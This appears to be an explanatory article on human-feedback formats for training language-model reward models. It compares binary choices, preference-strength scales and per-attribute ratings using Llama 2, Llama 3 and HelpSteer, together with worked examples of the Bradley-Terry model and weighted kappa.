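# Binary choices, preference-strength scales and per-attribute ratings in human feedback for language models

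## How rater judgments become a reward, and the three answer formats

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. It suits goals that people can recognise but cannot write down as a rule, such as a helpful tone or a clear explanation. Raters, whom the developer pays or recruits, read the model's answers and record their opinions. A second model learns to predict those opinions, and its predictions then serve as the reward for training the language model.

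Raters can give their judgments in three formats. In a binary choice, the rater says only which of two answers is better. On a preference-strength scale, the rater also says how much better it is, by picking a label from a short ordered list. In per-attribute rating, the rater scores one answer at a time on named qualities such as correctness and verbosity. Meta used a preference-strength scale with four labels for Llama 2, its 2023 family of language models. NVIDIA used scores on five attributes for HelpSteer, a dataset it published the same year.

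### From judgments to a reward

Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides the procedure into three steps. A developer first trains a language model to follow users' requests. The developer then collects raters' judgments and uses them to train a reward model, which can score any response. In the last step, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The reward model takes the raters' place in this step, so anything it learned wrongly from their labels can pass into the language model.

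A reward model is usually a language model with one part replaced. In *LLAMA 2*, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) started from a saved version of their chat model and swapped the layer that predicts the next word for one that outputs a single number. The input is a prompt and one response. They trained two such models, one for helpfulness and one for safety, because the two aims sometimes conflict.

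They then used the scores in two ways. In rejection sampling, the chat model writes several answers to each prompt, and is then trained on the highest-scoring one as if a person had written it as an example. In proximal policy optimization (PPO), the chat model writes one answer per prompt, and the score helps determine how much the next update raises or lowers the chance of similar answers. Rejection sampling needs only the order of the scores, but PPO also uses their size, so the gap between the scores of a good answer and a slightly better one affects training.

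A rater who compares two responses gives no score to either, yet the reward model has to score each response alone. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model. It assumes that every response has a hidden strength, and that the chance of preferring A to B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. If the strength is e raised to the power of the score r, this becomes

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

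The difference r(A) − r(B) is the reward gap. At a gap of 0, the two responses are equally likely to win. At a gap of 1, the higher-scored response wins with probability 0.73. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the gaps, so a score of 4 has no meaning by itself.

The reward model learns by making the raters' actual choices as probable as it can. For each pair the loss, the quantity that training reduces, is

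loss = −log P(chosen response preferred to rejected response)

with the natural logarithm. If the chosen response leads by a gap of 1, the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31. If it trails by 1, the probability falls to 0.27 and the loss rises to 1.31. A lead of 3 leaves a loss of only 0.05, so training mostly works on the pairs that the model still gets wrong or finds close.

This loss uses only which response in each pair won. A developer who wants to use a strength label has to change the formula, for instance by subtracting a margin from the reward gap so that strongly preferred responses must outscore the alternative by more. According to Lambert, the most common practice is to collect graded labels and then keep only which response was preferred.

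### Where people still supply the judgments

RLHF no longer dominates this part of training as it did in early 2023. Developers can reward correctness directly when a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics and coding. For other tasks, language models now do much of the judging. Lambert estimates that a human preference label costs about a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, while a language model's label costs less than a cent. Since late 2024, developers have also used rubrics, which are lists of criteria written for a single prompt. A language model checks the response against these criteria, which allows automatic grading of tasks that have no single right answer.

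Human judgments are still used where such checks are weak. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which introduces a later HelpSteer dataset, gives the example of an engaging story, whose pace and plot no program can verify. The paper also points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists to label data, although they had the strongest models and could have used those instead.

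As a rule of thumb, Lambert says that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while a language model's labels are consistent but reflect its systematic errors. Some pipelines therefore send the hard cases to people and the rest to a model. People also supply the reference labels that developers use to check automatic graders. Developers of the newest commercial models have not made public how they divide labeling between people and language models. Lambert reports that leading laboratories still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage, which is indirect evidence that they use it.

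### The three formats

An example from the rater instructions for *HELPSTEER* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) can show what a rater sees in each answer format. The prompt contains a passage about blue light and asks for a two-sentence summary. One response only copies the passage's opening sentence. Another summarizes the passage in two sentences, on the risk to the eyes and on why screens emit so much blue light. A third makes similar points in plainer words.

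**Binary choice.** The rater sees two of these responses and chooses the better one. Shown the copied sentence and the full summary, a rater clicks on the full summary, and the system records only that choice.

**Preference-strength scale.** For Llama 2, raters wrote a prompt, saw two responses from different variants of the model, and chose one. They then marked their choice as "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better / unsure". Raters could not mark a tie, so those who saw no difference still chose a response and used the last label. A rater comparing the copied sentence with the full summary would probably use "significantly better".

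**Per-attribute rating.** For HelpSteer, the rater scored each response separately from the others. There were five attributes, each on a five-point Likert scale, a short row of ordered answer options, here scored 0 to 4:

- Helpfulness: how useful the response is overall.
- Correctness: whether it is factual, free of mistakes and covers everything that the prompt asked for.
- Coherence: whether it is clear, consistent with itself and free of repetition.
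- Complexity: how advanced its language is, from a child's vocabulary to an expert's.
- Verbosity: how wordy or detailed it is, given what the prompt called for.

The guidelines attach a written description, or anchor, to each point of each scale. They also print the scores that the blue-light responses ought to receive:

| Response | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Complexity | Verbosity |
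|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied sentence | 0 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Full summary | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Plainer summary | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

The attribute ratings show that the copied sentence is perfectly coherent but useless, a combination that neither comparison format would record. However, they don't show which of the two good summaries the rater prefers, as a binary choice would have. Those summaries differ only in complexity, and a higher complexity score doesn't mean that a summary is better or worse.

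### Ordinal and interval labels

The four Llama 2 labels are ordinal, meaning that they have an order but no defined distances between them. If a researcher codes them as 0, 1, 2 and 3, "significantly better" counts three times as much as "slightly better", but the codes 0, 1, 2 and 10 would fit the raters' answers just as well. Interval labels also have equal distances between neighbouring points, as degrees on a thermometer do. Treating one label as three times another requires both equal steps and a zero that means "no difference".

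Researchers do arithmetic with such labels anyway. HelpSteer3-Preference uses a scale from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), and raters cannot choose 0. For each pair of responses, Wang and colleagues average the three judgments that lie closest together and round the result. If those judgments are 1, 1 and 3, two raters found the second response slightly better and one found it much better. The average is 1.67, which rounds to 2 ("better"), a label none of them chose. The median, which depends only on order, would be 1.

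The same numbering puts −1 and 1 two units apart, as far as 1 and 3. Two raters who slightly prefer opposite responses therefore count as no further apart than two who prefer the same response by different amounts. That decision may be sensible, since two slight and opposite preferences do suggest that the responses are close, but the researchers made it without the raters' input. Attribute scores raise the same difficulty. HelpSteer's average helpfulness of 2.79 has a clear meaning only if the step from 0 to 1 is as large as the step from 3 to 4.

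Under the Bradley-Terry model, each extra unit of reward gap multiplies the odds that the higher-reward response is preferred by about 2.7, so equal gaps mean the same thing anywhere on the scale. Preference-strength labels are ordinal, so the distances between them are undefined. Converting a label into a reward gap therefore requires choosing those distances.

### Weighted kappa

Before training on graded labels, a developer will want to know whether two raters give the same ones. The share of identical labels is a poor guide. Raters sometimes agree by luck, and a near miss is a smaller failure than a contradiction. Weighted kappa corrects for both. It gives every disagreement a weight that grows with the distance between the two labels, and compares the total with what chance would produce if each rater used each label just as often as before but without regard to the other. In the form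 given in *Analysis of the Weighted Kappa and Its Maximum with Markov Moves*, the definition is

weighted kappa = 1 − (observed weighted disagreement / weighted disagreement expected by chance)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance. For three categories, *A comprehensive guide to study the agreement and reliability* gives linear weights of 0, 1 and 2 for labels zero, one or two steps apart. Quadratic weights are 0, 1 and 4.

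Take an invented case in which raters A and B label nine pairs. They always pick the same winner and differ only about the strength. The cells count pairs:

| | B: slightly better | B: better | B: significantly better |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: slightly better | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| A: better | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A: significantly better | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The raters agree on five pairs and are one step apart on four. With quadratic weights, the observed disagreement is 4 × 1 = 4. Each rater used each label three times, so chance would put 3 × 3 / 9 = 1 pair in every cell. Four cells are one step off the diagonal and two are two steps off, so the expected disagreement is 4 × 1 + 2 × 4 = 12. Weighted kappa is 1 − 4/12, or 0.67.

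Suppose that all four disagreements were between "slightly" and "significantly", with each rater's totals unchanged. The raters would still agree on five of the nine pairs, and unweighted kappa would still be 0.33, but quadratic kappa would drop to 1 − 16/12, or −0.33.

The choice of weights changes weighted kappa considerably, even when the labels stay the same. In the first table, linear weights give 0.50 and quadratic weights give 0.67. Real ratings show a similar gap. *Rating scales to inform balance exercise difficulty during rehabilitation* compared patients' ratings with a physical therapist's on a five-point scale, and one set of ratings yielded 0.58 with linear weights and 0.74 with quadratic ones. A weighted kappa is therefore hard to interpret if its weights aren't reported. Wang and colleagues use quadratic weights for HelpSteer3-Preference, so "much better" in opposite directions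 counts as a far larger disagreement than "slightly better" in opposite directions.

### Why the format matters

The answer format determines what we can learn about people's preferences, and binary choices reveal less than the reward scores suggest. Suppose 100 raters compare the same two responses. If 73 of them choose A, the Bradley-Terry model fits a reward gap of about 1, even if those 73 feel strongly and the other 27 barely care. If all 100 choose A, the best-fitting gap has no upper limit, even if each rater finds A only slightly better. The gap measures how predictable the choice is, not how much the difference matters to the raters.

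A strength scale would record that difference, at least as a ranking, but not the reason for it. Wang and colleagues raise this objection to what they call "black-box" preferences in the HelpSteer paper. If raters often choose the longer response, a reward model may learn to value length itself, and nothing in the labels corrects it. Separate scores for correctness and verbosity make it possible to look for that error. But they cover only the qualities that someone thought to name beforehand, and they don't by themselves show how a rater would trade one quality against another.

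A developer can discard detail later by reducing strength labels to winners and losers or by merging five scores into one. But a developer who collected only binary choices has to ask the raters again to learn how strong their preferences were or the reasons for them.

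## What each format asks the rater to judge

A rater making a binary choice usually has to weigh several differences between the responses, even though picking one seems the easiest of the three tasks. If one response is more accurate and the other is easier to read, the rater has to decide how much accuracy is worth giving up for readability. Two raters who agree about every quality of both responses can still decide this differently and choose different winners, and the label doesn't record how they decided.

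### Choosing the better response

In *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, Thurstone (1927) worked out how to turn choices between two items into measurements. His examples include lifted weights, shades of gray and handwriting samples. His method requires the researcher to specify which attribute people should compare, and the word "better" doesn't do this by itself. For Llama 2, Touvron and colleagues wrote separate guidelines for helpfulness and safety, so the same pair of responses could have a different winner under each. Their example is detailed instructions for making a bomb, which might count as helpful but are unsafe.

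According to Thurstone, a person who looks at the same handwriting sample twice may see a different degree of excellence in it each time. The person calls A better than B whenever A happens to look better at that moment. Each judgment gives only a direction, and the researcher works out the distance from how often A wins:

S_A − S_B = x · √(σ_A² + σ_B² − 2rσ_Aσ_B)

Here S_A and S_B are the degrees of excellence that the person most often sees in A and B. The two σ terms measure how much those impressions vary, and r is the correlation between them. The number x is A's share of wins converted into standard deviations, so a 50% share gives 0 and an 84% share gives 1. The Bradley-Terry model is similar, but it uses a logistic curve instead of a normal one and has no separate spread for each response.

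The correlation gives a reason to expect comparisons to be steadier than single scores. A person in a generous mood sees more excellence in both samples, which makes r positive, and much of the mood's effect cancels out when the two are compared. When the person scores one sample alone, the mood's full effect stays in the score. Suppose that A is typically better by one unit and that each impression has a standard deviation of one unit. A then wins 76% of the time if r = 0 and 84% if r = 0.5. Thurstone also describes an opposite effect, in which an unusually fine sample makes the one beside it look worse and r becomes negative.

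*JUDGMENTBENCH* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) credits Thurstone with observing that people tell two things apart more reliably than they assign a value to one. But Thurstone's 1927 paper presents a model of paired judgments and does not test them against ratings.

Thurstone's law describes one person who judges the same pair many times, while a developer usually has a few raters judge each pair once. Thurstone thought it safe to extend the law from one person to a group unless the group was "split in some curious way" by prejudices about particular elements. Raters of chatbot responses may well be split this way. If half of them love bullet points and half hate them, a bulleted response wins about 50% of the time, the same as if nobody cared.

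### Four meanings of "how much better"

A strength label adds a size to the direction, and raters can understand that size in at least four ways. They may report the gap in quality, their confidence in the choice, the share of other people who would agree, or how much it would matter if a user got the worse response. Often all four point the same way. These invented pairs show how they can come apart:

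| Pair of responses | Gap in quality | Rater's confidence | Expected agreement | Stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same recipe, once with a spelling mistake | Tiny | High | Nearly everyone | Low |
| Two tax calculations, one wrong, that the rater cannot check | Large | Low | About half | High |
| A comic and a solemn wedding toast | Large, to this rater | High | Divided | Low |
| The right and the wrong release year for a film | Large | High | Nearly everyone | Low |
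| The right and the wrong dose of a child's medicine | Large | High | Nearly everyone | Very high |

The lowest label on the Llama 2 scale, "negligibly better / unsure", covers both a small difference in quality and uncertainty about which response is better. A rater would use it for two recipes when one is clearly better but the difference hardly matters, and also for two tax calculations when one is much better but the rater can't tell which. If a developer treats the label as a small difference in quality, the reward model learns to give a right and a wrong tax calculation nearly equal scores.

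Reward model accuracy doesn't show whether raters used the strength labels to report how much better a response was or how sure they were of their choice. The helpfulness reward model of Touvron and colleagues matched the rater's choice on 80.7% of pairs marked "significantly better". This fell to 67.5% for "better", 60.9% for "slightly better" and 54.7% for the lowest label, where guessing would give 50%. Touvron and colleagues attribute the decline to the responses being more similar, which makes the choice depend more on subjective judgment and fine detail. But a model also couldn't predict the labels of raters who were guessing between two very different responses.

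*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes a successor to the HelpSteer dataset in which raters scored two responses on the attributes and then compared them. The comparison scale doesn't use the word "unsure", and its weakest options state that one response is "slightly better" than the other. Raters could skip a task they couldn't judge well, but a rater who was unsure and didn't skip would probably still have chosen "slightly better".

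The same level of expected agreement can also reflect different gaps in quality for a purely statistical reason. *Equally Often Noticed Differences* applies the law of comparative judgment to three specimens, A, B and C. People's impressions of B vary 1.5 times as much as their impressions of A, and their impressions of C vary 1.5 times as much as those of B. B beats A in 71% of judgments, and C beats B equally often. Yet the gap between B and C is 1.5 times the gap between A and B, because it takes a larger gap to produce the same agreement about more ambiguous specimens. By the same reasoning, a 71% majority could reflect a larger gap between two poems than between two unit conversions.

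### Preference or assessment

Raters also need to know whose standard to apply. Some questions call for introspection, where raters report what they themselves would like, while others call for assessment, where raters make a claim about the responses and could be wrong.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) is a clear case of introspection. Its 87 participants supplied queries from their own ChatGPT histories, compared two responses to each, and chose the one they would prefer to receive. One of the two responses was written with access to stored facts about the participant. HelpSteer2-Preference uses assessments such as "Response 1 is much better than Response 2". The Llama 2 procedure mixes the two. Raters first chose a response "based on provided criteria", and then labeled how strongly they preferred it.

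A Llama 2 rater might personally enjoy long, chatty answers but have criteria that favor directness. The rater follows the criteria and chooses the short response, then has to say how strongly they prefer it, though personally they don't prefer it at all. They might pick "slightly better" as a compromise, or ignore personal taste and pick "significantly better". Two raters with identical views of the responses could therefore give different labels because they understood the question differently.

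The distinction also affects how a developer should treat disagreement. Two people can both be right if one would prefer to receive A and the other B, but if one asserts that A is much better and the other asserts the opposite, at least one has misapplied the criteria, or the criteria are too vague. For HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues discarded pairs on which even the three closest judgments were more than two points apart, because they couldn't estimate the true preference with confidence. That rule is reasonable for assessments, but for an introspective question it would remove real differences in taste.

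Someone else's assessment can be a poor guide to what a user prefers. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, a language model judge saw the query, the stored facts about the user and both responses. It predicted the user's choice 59.6% of the time, even though the test included only pairs on which the user had a strong preference. It also picked the personalized response far more often than users did. A human outsider might do better, but still wouldn't know whether the user wants to see the stored facts in the answer.

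Raters using HelpSteer's helpfulness scale have to predict another person's satisfaction, because the scale's anchors refer to what the user was looking for. Scale AI, the company that recruited the raters, wrote about half of the prompts, and Wang and colleagues generated the rest from templates. The template prompts had no user, so raters had to imagine one. Llama 2 raters wrote their own prompts, so they knew what they had wanted.

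### Matching a response to a description

In per-attribute rating, the rater reads a response and finds the anchor that fits it best, without needing to name a winner. For correctness, for example, a mostly accurate answer that leaves out a small amount of information gets a 3. Helpfulness is an overall judgment, so the rater still has to weigh qualities against each other, but the rater can consider the other attributes one at a time.

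HelpSteer's helpfulness, correctness and coherence scores are evaluative, so a higher score means the response is better in that respect. Its complexity and verbosity scores are descriptive. A response with a complexity of 4 reads as if an expert wrote it, which may suit a lawyer but frustrate a child. Averaging all five scores would therefore reward long and difficult answers even when users didn't want them.

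In HelpSteer, Wang and colleagues found that helpfulness ratings correlated more strongly with correctness (0.85) and coherence (0.63) than with complexity (0.24) and verbosity (0.26). Together, the four attributes accounted for 73% of the variance in helpfulness. The remaining 27% includes inconsistency between raters and any qualities the scales didn't cover.

A descriptive scale can still require difficult judgments. HelpSteer's guidelines define verbosity relative to what a user would expect, so raters can't just count words. If the prompt is a yes-or-no question, "yes" is succinct, while an answer that restates the question and gives reasons is verbose. That longer answer might count as short if the user had asked for an explanation. A rater who misjudges what the user expected will give the wrong score even if they understand the response perfectly. When Wang and colleagues later measured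 the verbosity of trained models, they counted characters, which doesn't account for what the user expected.

The HelpSteer paper describes complexity in two ways. The main text defines it as intellectual depth, judged by whether the author would need deep expertise, while the instructions to raters focus on vocabulary and sentence structure. The two usually go together, but a physicist might explain relativity with great depth in words a child can follow. Raters who followed the instructions would give that explanation a low score, and a developer who had read only the main text would think the score meant it lacked depth.

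Raters may also fail to judge attributes independently, even when each has its own scale. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment in which students watched an interview with a teacher who had a European accent. Half saw the teacher answer warmly, and the other half saw the same teacher answer coldly. Most students in the warm group found the teacher's appearance, mannerisms and accent attractive, while most in the cold group found them irritating. Both groups denied that their overall liking had affected these ratings. Psychologists call this influence a halo effect, and Yang and colleagues list it among the known weaknesses of scoring by separate criteria.

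A halo effect could account for part of the 0.85 correlation between correctness and helpfulness, since raters who liked a response may have checked it less carefully for mistakes. But wrong answers really are less helpful, and HelpSteer's definition of correctness includes covering everything the prompt asked for, which overlaps with helpfulness. The correlation alone can't separate these explanations.

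### The blue-light summaries in each format

In HelpSteer's blue-light example, the copied sentence is clearly worse than both other responses. The two good summaries are harder to compare because their scores differ only in complexity, which describes a response without measuring how good it is.

A rater who makes a binary choice still has to pick one of the two summaries. The full summary keeps the passage's explanation that screens give off more blue light because they use liquid crystal displays. The plainer summary leaves this out and links eye damage especially to "prolonged exposure" to screens, which the passage never mentions. A rater who wants a faithful summary would choose the full one, while a rater who imagines a reader in a hurry might choose the plainer one for its simple wording.

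With a preference-strength scale, the rater who noticed the added claim has to decide how serious it is. They might choose "slightly better" if they think few readers would notice or be misled, or "better" if they consider adding facts a basic failure in a summary. A rater who saw no real difference could choose the lowest label on the Llama 2 scale, but would have to call one summary slightly better on the HelpSteer2-Preference scale.

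HelpSteer's anchors for a correctness of 3 or 4 rule out hallucinated information, while the anchor for 2 allows minor hallucinations. A strict rater could therefore give the plainer summary a 2 because of its added claim, although the guidelines give it a 4. Whoever wrote the guidelines either missed the claim or thought it harmless. The claim is easier to spot when the two summaries are side by side, because only one of them contains it.

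Raters often prefer one of two responses that have the same helpfulness score. In HelpSteer2-Preference, they consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of such pairs.

### Judging responses together or alone

Seeing a second response can change which qualities matter most to a rater. Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked 116 students how much they would pay for used music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and looked new, while the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Students who saw both offered more for the larger dictionary. When each student saw only one, the average offer was higher for the one that looked new. This second difference was weak by itself (p = 0.1), but the reversal between the two conditions was highly significant.

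Hsee's explanation is that most people don't know whether 10,000 entries is a lot until they see another dictionary, but everyone knows a torn cover is bad. A quality that is hard to judge alone therefore counts for more in a comparison. Hsee (1998) found the same pattern with dinnerware. People who saw only one set valued 24 intact pieces more highly than a set with those 24, seven more intact pieces and a few broken ones. People who saw both sets valued the larger one more highly. Hsee, Blount and Loewenstein later reviewed many studies that found such shifts.

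A spelling mistake or a rude tone is easy to notice in a single chatbot response, but a missing point is easy to overlook until another response includes it. Raters who score responses one at a time may therefore give too much weight to polish and too little to coverage. This is an inference from experiments on consumer goods, and trained raters who know the subject may notice a missing point without a second response to compare.

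Written anchors may reduce the problem. In another of Hsee's experiments, students priced CD players that differed in sound distortion and in the number of discs they held. Few students knew whether 0.01% distortion was good or bad, and the preferred player again depended on whether they saw one player or both. When Hsee told other students that most players ranged from 0.002% to 0.012%, the reversal disappeared. An anchor similarly helps a rater place a single response within a range, though phrases such as "mostly accurate" are much vaguer than a percentage.

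A developer should also check what raters could see while scoring. HelpSteer's raters scored each response separately, but Wang and colleagues told them in the instructions that they would receive a variable number of outputs, so some may have had other responses in mind. In HelpSteer2-Preference, raters could see both responses when they scored each one, so they could compare them even though the format was per-attribute ratings.

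Neither comparing answers nor judging each one alone is always the right method. Most chatbot users see one answer, so a comparison may bring out differences that no user would notice. But a comparison also makes it easier to catch omissions, such as a missing safety warning, that can harm users who don't notice them.

Survey researchers have long debated a similar choice between ranking and rating. *The measurement of values in surveys* (Alwin and Krosnick, 1985) compared the two methods using the 1980 General Social Survey, a US national survey. Both methods put values in a similar order for the population as a whole, but they produced different results about how individuals differed. Krosnick and Alwin's *A test of the form-resistant correlation hypothesis* followed up evidence that the two methods also produce different correlations. One likely reason is that moving one value up a ranking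 moves another down, whereas people can rate every value as very important.

Raters who score responses can likewise give two of them the same score, which a forced choice doesn't allow. The analogy is imperfect because these surveys ranked values against each other, while a chatbot rater compares whole responses. Survey researchers also didn't agree that ranking was the better method. Maio, Roese and colleagues (1996) argued in *Rankings, ratings and the measurement of values* that ratings were more valid.

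### Do raters have a strength to report?

All strength labels assume that raters can sense how much better one response is than another and report it. This assumption is reasonable even if one accepts Nisbett and Wilson's skepticism about introspection. They accepted that people know their own feelings and evaluations better than an observer does, although they argued that people have little or no access to the mental processes behind their judgments. On this view, a rater can sensibly report a strong preference, but a written reason for it deserves more suspicion.

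The data also suggest that the strength labels are informative. Llama 2's reward models predicted strong preferences much more accurately than weak ones. When ten participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* repeated their judgments three days later, they chose the same side in 73.9% of the pairs they had marked "much better" and 58.6% of those marked "slightly better".

These results show that the order of the labels carries information, but raters who reported only their confidence would probably produce the same pattern, so the results are weak evidence that the labels measure a gap in quality. Nisbett and Wilson also reviewed experiments in which people's reports of their own evaluations seemed incomplete. In one, participants agreed to a second series of electric shocks after hearing either a good reason or a poor one. Those given the poor reason learned faster and had weaker physical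 reactions to the shocks, but they didn't report significantly less pain.

The opposing view is that raters make up a strength of preference when asked for one. Nisbett and Wilson asked 52 passersby to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered. A rater who must choose between two almost identical responses is in a similar situation.

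HelpSteer2-Preference shows a much smaller imbalance of this kind. Raters preferred the second response in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%, and in the rest their ratings averaged out to no preference. The difference was especially large among slight preferences. Wang and colleagues note that stronger models may have written more of the second responses, so position may not be the cause.

The stocking study is an extreme case, however. Nisbett and Wilson say they mostly chose situations where they expected people to be wrong about their reasons. They also expect reports to be accurate when the real influences are noticeable and plausible, as when one response answers the question and the other doesn't. Ericsson and Simon, whom *Preliminary Comments Designed to Suspend* quotes as their main opponents, argued in 1984 that verbal reports were a rich source of data, especially when combined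 with other evidence.

A judgment formed on the spot can also be consistent. Thurstone called his psychological scale "at best an artificial construct" and assumed that impressions fluctuate, but he could still measure distances on it from repeated choices. Hsee's results suggest that people's judgments become more stable when they know the range of possible values. A developer who collects strength labels is therefore also measuring the effects of the other response and the wording of the scale. A response that is "much better" than a poor alternative may be only "slightly better" than a good one, so the label alone doesn't show how good either response is.

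Training can also make raters more consistent. Nisbett and Wilson discuss studies of clinical psychologists and stockbrokers, whose accounts of how they weighed evidence partly matched their actual decisions. The researchers suspected that these professionals were recalling rules they had learned rather than observing their own thinking. Raters who have studied detailed guidelines may do the same. Developers want this when raters are assessing answers, but when raters are asked which answer they would prefer to receive, they may repeat the developer's preferences instead of giving their own.

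## Designing and running a preference-strength scale

A developer influences the labels by choosing how the scale is worded and which responses raters see. Llama 2 is a useful first example because Meta collected more than a million comparisons and described its method.

### How Meta collected the Llama 2 comparisons

Llama 2's raters wrote a prompt, chose between two responses and recorded how strongly they preferred the one they chose. To make the responses more diverse, Meta used two variants of the model and varied the temperature, which controls how random the word choice is.

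Touvron and colleagues say they chose comparisons over other formats mainly to get the greatest possible diversity of prompts. They probably reasoned that a rater who only picks a winner and a label finishes sooner than one who ranks many responses or scores each on several scales, and so has time for more prompts. If so, Meta's reason was to cover more situations on a given budget, and it wasn't claiming that comparisons are more accurate.

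Raters worked on helpfulness and safety separately. For safety, they were told to write adversarial prompts, meant to draw out unsafe responses, and they also recorded whether each response was safe. Only the chosen response was safe in 18% of the safety pairs, both were safe in 47%, and neither was in 35%. Touvron and colleagues left out every pair in which a rater had preferred an unsafe response to a safe one, because they believed that people would prefer the safer response. Readers therefore can't tell from the safety data how often raters preferred the unsafe one.

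Candidates had to pass four tests to work on Meta's data collection tasks. One covered grammar, reading and writing. Another included questions on sensitive topics and on ranking answers, and candidates had to agree with Meta's criteria on 80% of them. A third had 31 questions on grading and ranking, and candidates passed if they matched the Meta team's preferences on more than 26. In the last test, they wrote their own responses. This screening is suitable when raters are meant to apply Meta's standard, but it makes them a poor sample of public taste.

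Meta collected its 1,418,091 comparisons in 14 weekly batches, which grew from 5,561 comparisons to 249,356. It kept collecting because a reward model trained on an older chat model's responses can quickly become less accurate on a newer model's. Raters wrote fairly simple prompts at first and harder ones later.

As the chat model improved, the share of pairs marked "negligibly better / unsure" rose sharply and the share marked "significantly better" fell. Touvron and colleagues explain that raters were increasingly choosing between two good responses. Labels can therefore shift from one batch to the next without raters changing their standards. A developer can get more strong preferences by pairing a good model with a weak one, but those pairs provide less information about the fine distinctions the good model still has to learn.

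### Wording the labels

In an early example, OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), raters used a nine-point scale to report how confident they were that one summary was better than the other. People use such a scale differently, so the researchers calculated a separate threshold for each rater, above which they expected the rater's choices to match the researchers' own 80% of the time. To select reward models, they used only labels above the rater's threshold.

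This adjustment was possible because researchers can partly check a rater's confidence. The rater's confident choices should match the researchers' choices more often than the hesitant ones do. There is no equally simple way to check a label for the size of a quality gap, but a confidence scale doesn't measure that gap.

Raters for OpenAI's question-answering system, *WebGPT* (2021), instead judged the size of the difference, choosing between "A much better", "A better", "Equally good", "B better" and "B much better". The lowest label on Meta's Llama 2 scale, "negligibly better / unsure", combined the size of the difference with the rater's confidence. Meta changed that label to "marginally better" for its next generation of models (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024). The new label refers only to the size of the difference, although unsure raters still have to choose an option.

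"Marginally better" and "slightly better" mean nearly the same thing, so raters may tell them apart only by their position in the list. Meta discarded pairs with either label before training, so any confusion between the two did little harm. A developer who plans to treat the two labels differently needs a written rule for choosing between them.

### How many levels to offer

More levels let raters express finer differences, but developers have often merged or discarded the extra levels. WebGPT's raters compared answers on several points, including unsupported information and coherence, before giving an overall verdict. The researchers trained only on the overall verdict and merged "much better" with "better". Training the reward model to also predict some of the other information raters gave didn't significantly improve its accuracy.

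For Llama 3, Meta trained only on pairs marked "significantly better" or "better" and left out the rest as too similar. The four labels were thus used mainly to filter the data. A two-level scale could have done the same if raters had applied the same cutoff, but four levels let Meta choose the cutoff after seeing the data.

That filter becomes expensive if most responses are good, because the developer pays for many comparisons it then discards. Meta made the prompts more complex as Llama 3 improved, to target areas where the model was still weak. It also asked raters to improve the winning response after ranking a pair, either by editing it or by prompting the model with feedback. Some prompts therefore had three ranked responses, with the edited one at the top. The edited response gives the reward model an example better than either original response, which a strength label can't provide.

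The scales compare as follows:

| Scale | Levels in each direction | Option for a tie |
|---|---|---|
| *WebGPT* | 2 | "Equally good" |
| Llama 2, training data | 4 | None |
| Llama 2, evaluation of finished models | 3 | "About the same" |
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | 4 | None |
| HelpSteer2-Preference and HelpSteer3-Preference | 3 | None |

A developer who expects most pairs of responses to be close in quality needs more labels for small differences than for large ones. Two of the four Llama 2 labels describe small differences, while the HelpSteer scales have only "slightly better" to cover everything from no clear difference to a modest advantage.

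### Ties and forced choices

For HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues left out an option for two equally good responses, to keep raters from avoiding a choice and make them look more closely at small differences. They cite Llama 2 and Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) as precedents. Anthropic's raters saw two responses and chose the more helpful and honest one, or the more harmful one when they were trying to provoke bad behavior.

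The argument for leaving out a tie option is strongest when a tie is the easiest answer. A rater paid by the task can mark two long responses as equal without finishing either, while a forced choice at least encourages the rater to find a reason to prefer one. The rater can still choose at random, though, and a random choice looks the same in the data as a considered one.

The argument against a forced choice is that raters have to invent a difference when two responses are equally good. The passersby who chose between identical stockings did this without noticing. No rater could choose 0 in HelpSteer2-Preference, but 22% of pairs still had an overall preference of 0 because raters preferred opposite responses and their scores roughly canceled out. Wang and colleagues excluded these pairs from training. In explaining their preference, some raters also wrote that the two responses were equal.

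Under the guidelines for both HelpSteer preference datasets, a rater who finds two responses tied should slightly prefer the shorter one. This rule makes raters more consistent, but it also turns a lack of preference into a preference for brevity. In the reward model's training data, such a label looks the same as one from a rater who found the longer response tiresome. If the developer doesn't want to reward brevity for its own sake, a tie option is safer than this rule.

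Meta forced a choice when collecting training data for Llama 2 but allowed ties when comparing the finished models with competitors. In those comparisons, raters could answer "About the same", and Touvron and colleagues reported wins, ties and losses. Forcing a choice makes less sense in an evaluation, where readers want to know about ties. The standard training loss requires a winner, so it can't use ties, but a developer can drop tied pairs, just as Wang and colleagues dropped those that averaged to 0. A tie option lets each rater report a tie directly, so the developer doesn't have to infer it from disagreement between several raters.

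Researchers still use and study both designs that allow ties and designs that don't. In *TaP* (2025), three doctoral students labeled each pair of responses as a win for one side or a "Tie", to check preference labels that language models had produced. *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) describes a user study that assigned people to one of six interfaces for judging text summaries or image colors. One interface required a strict ranking of all the options, while another also let people express indifference.

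### When both responses are bad

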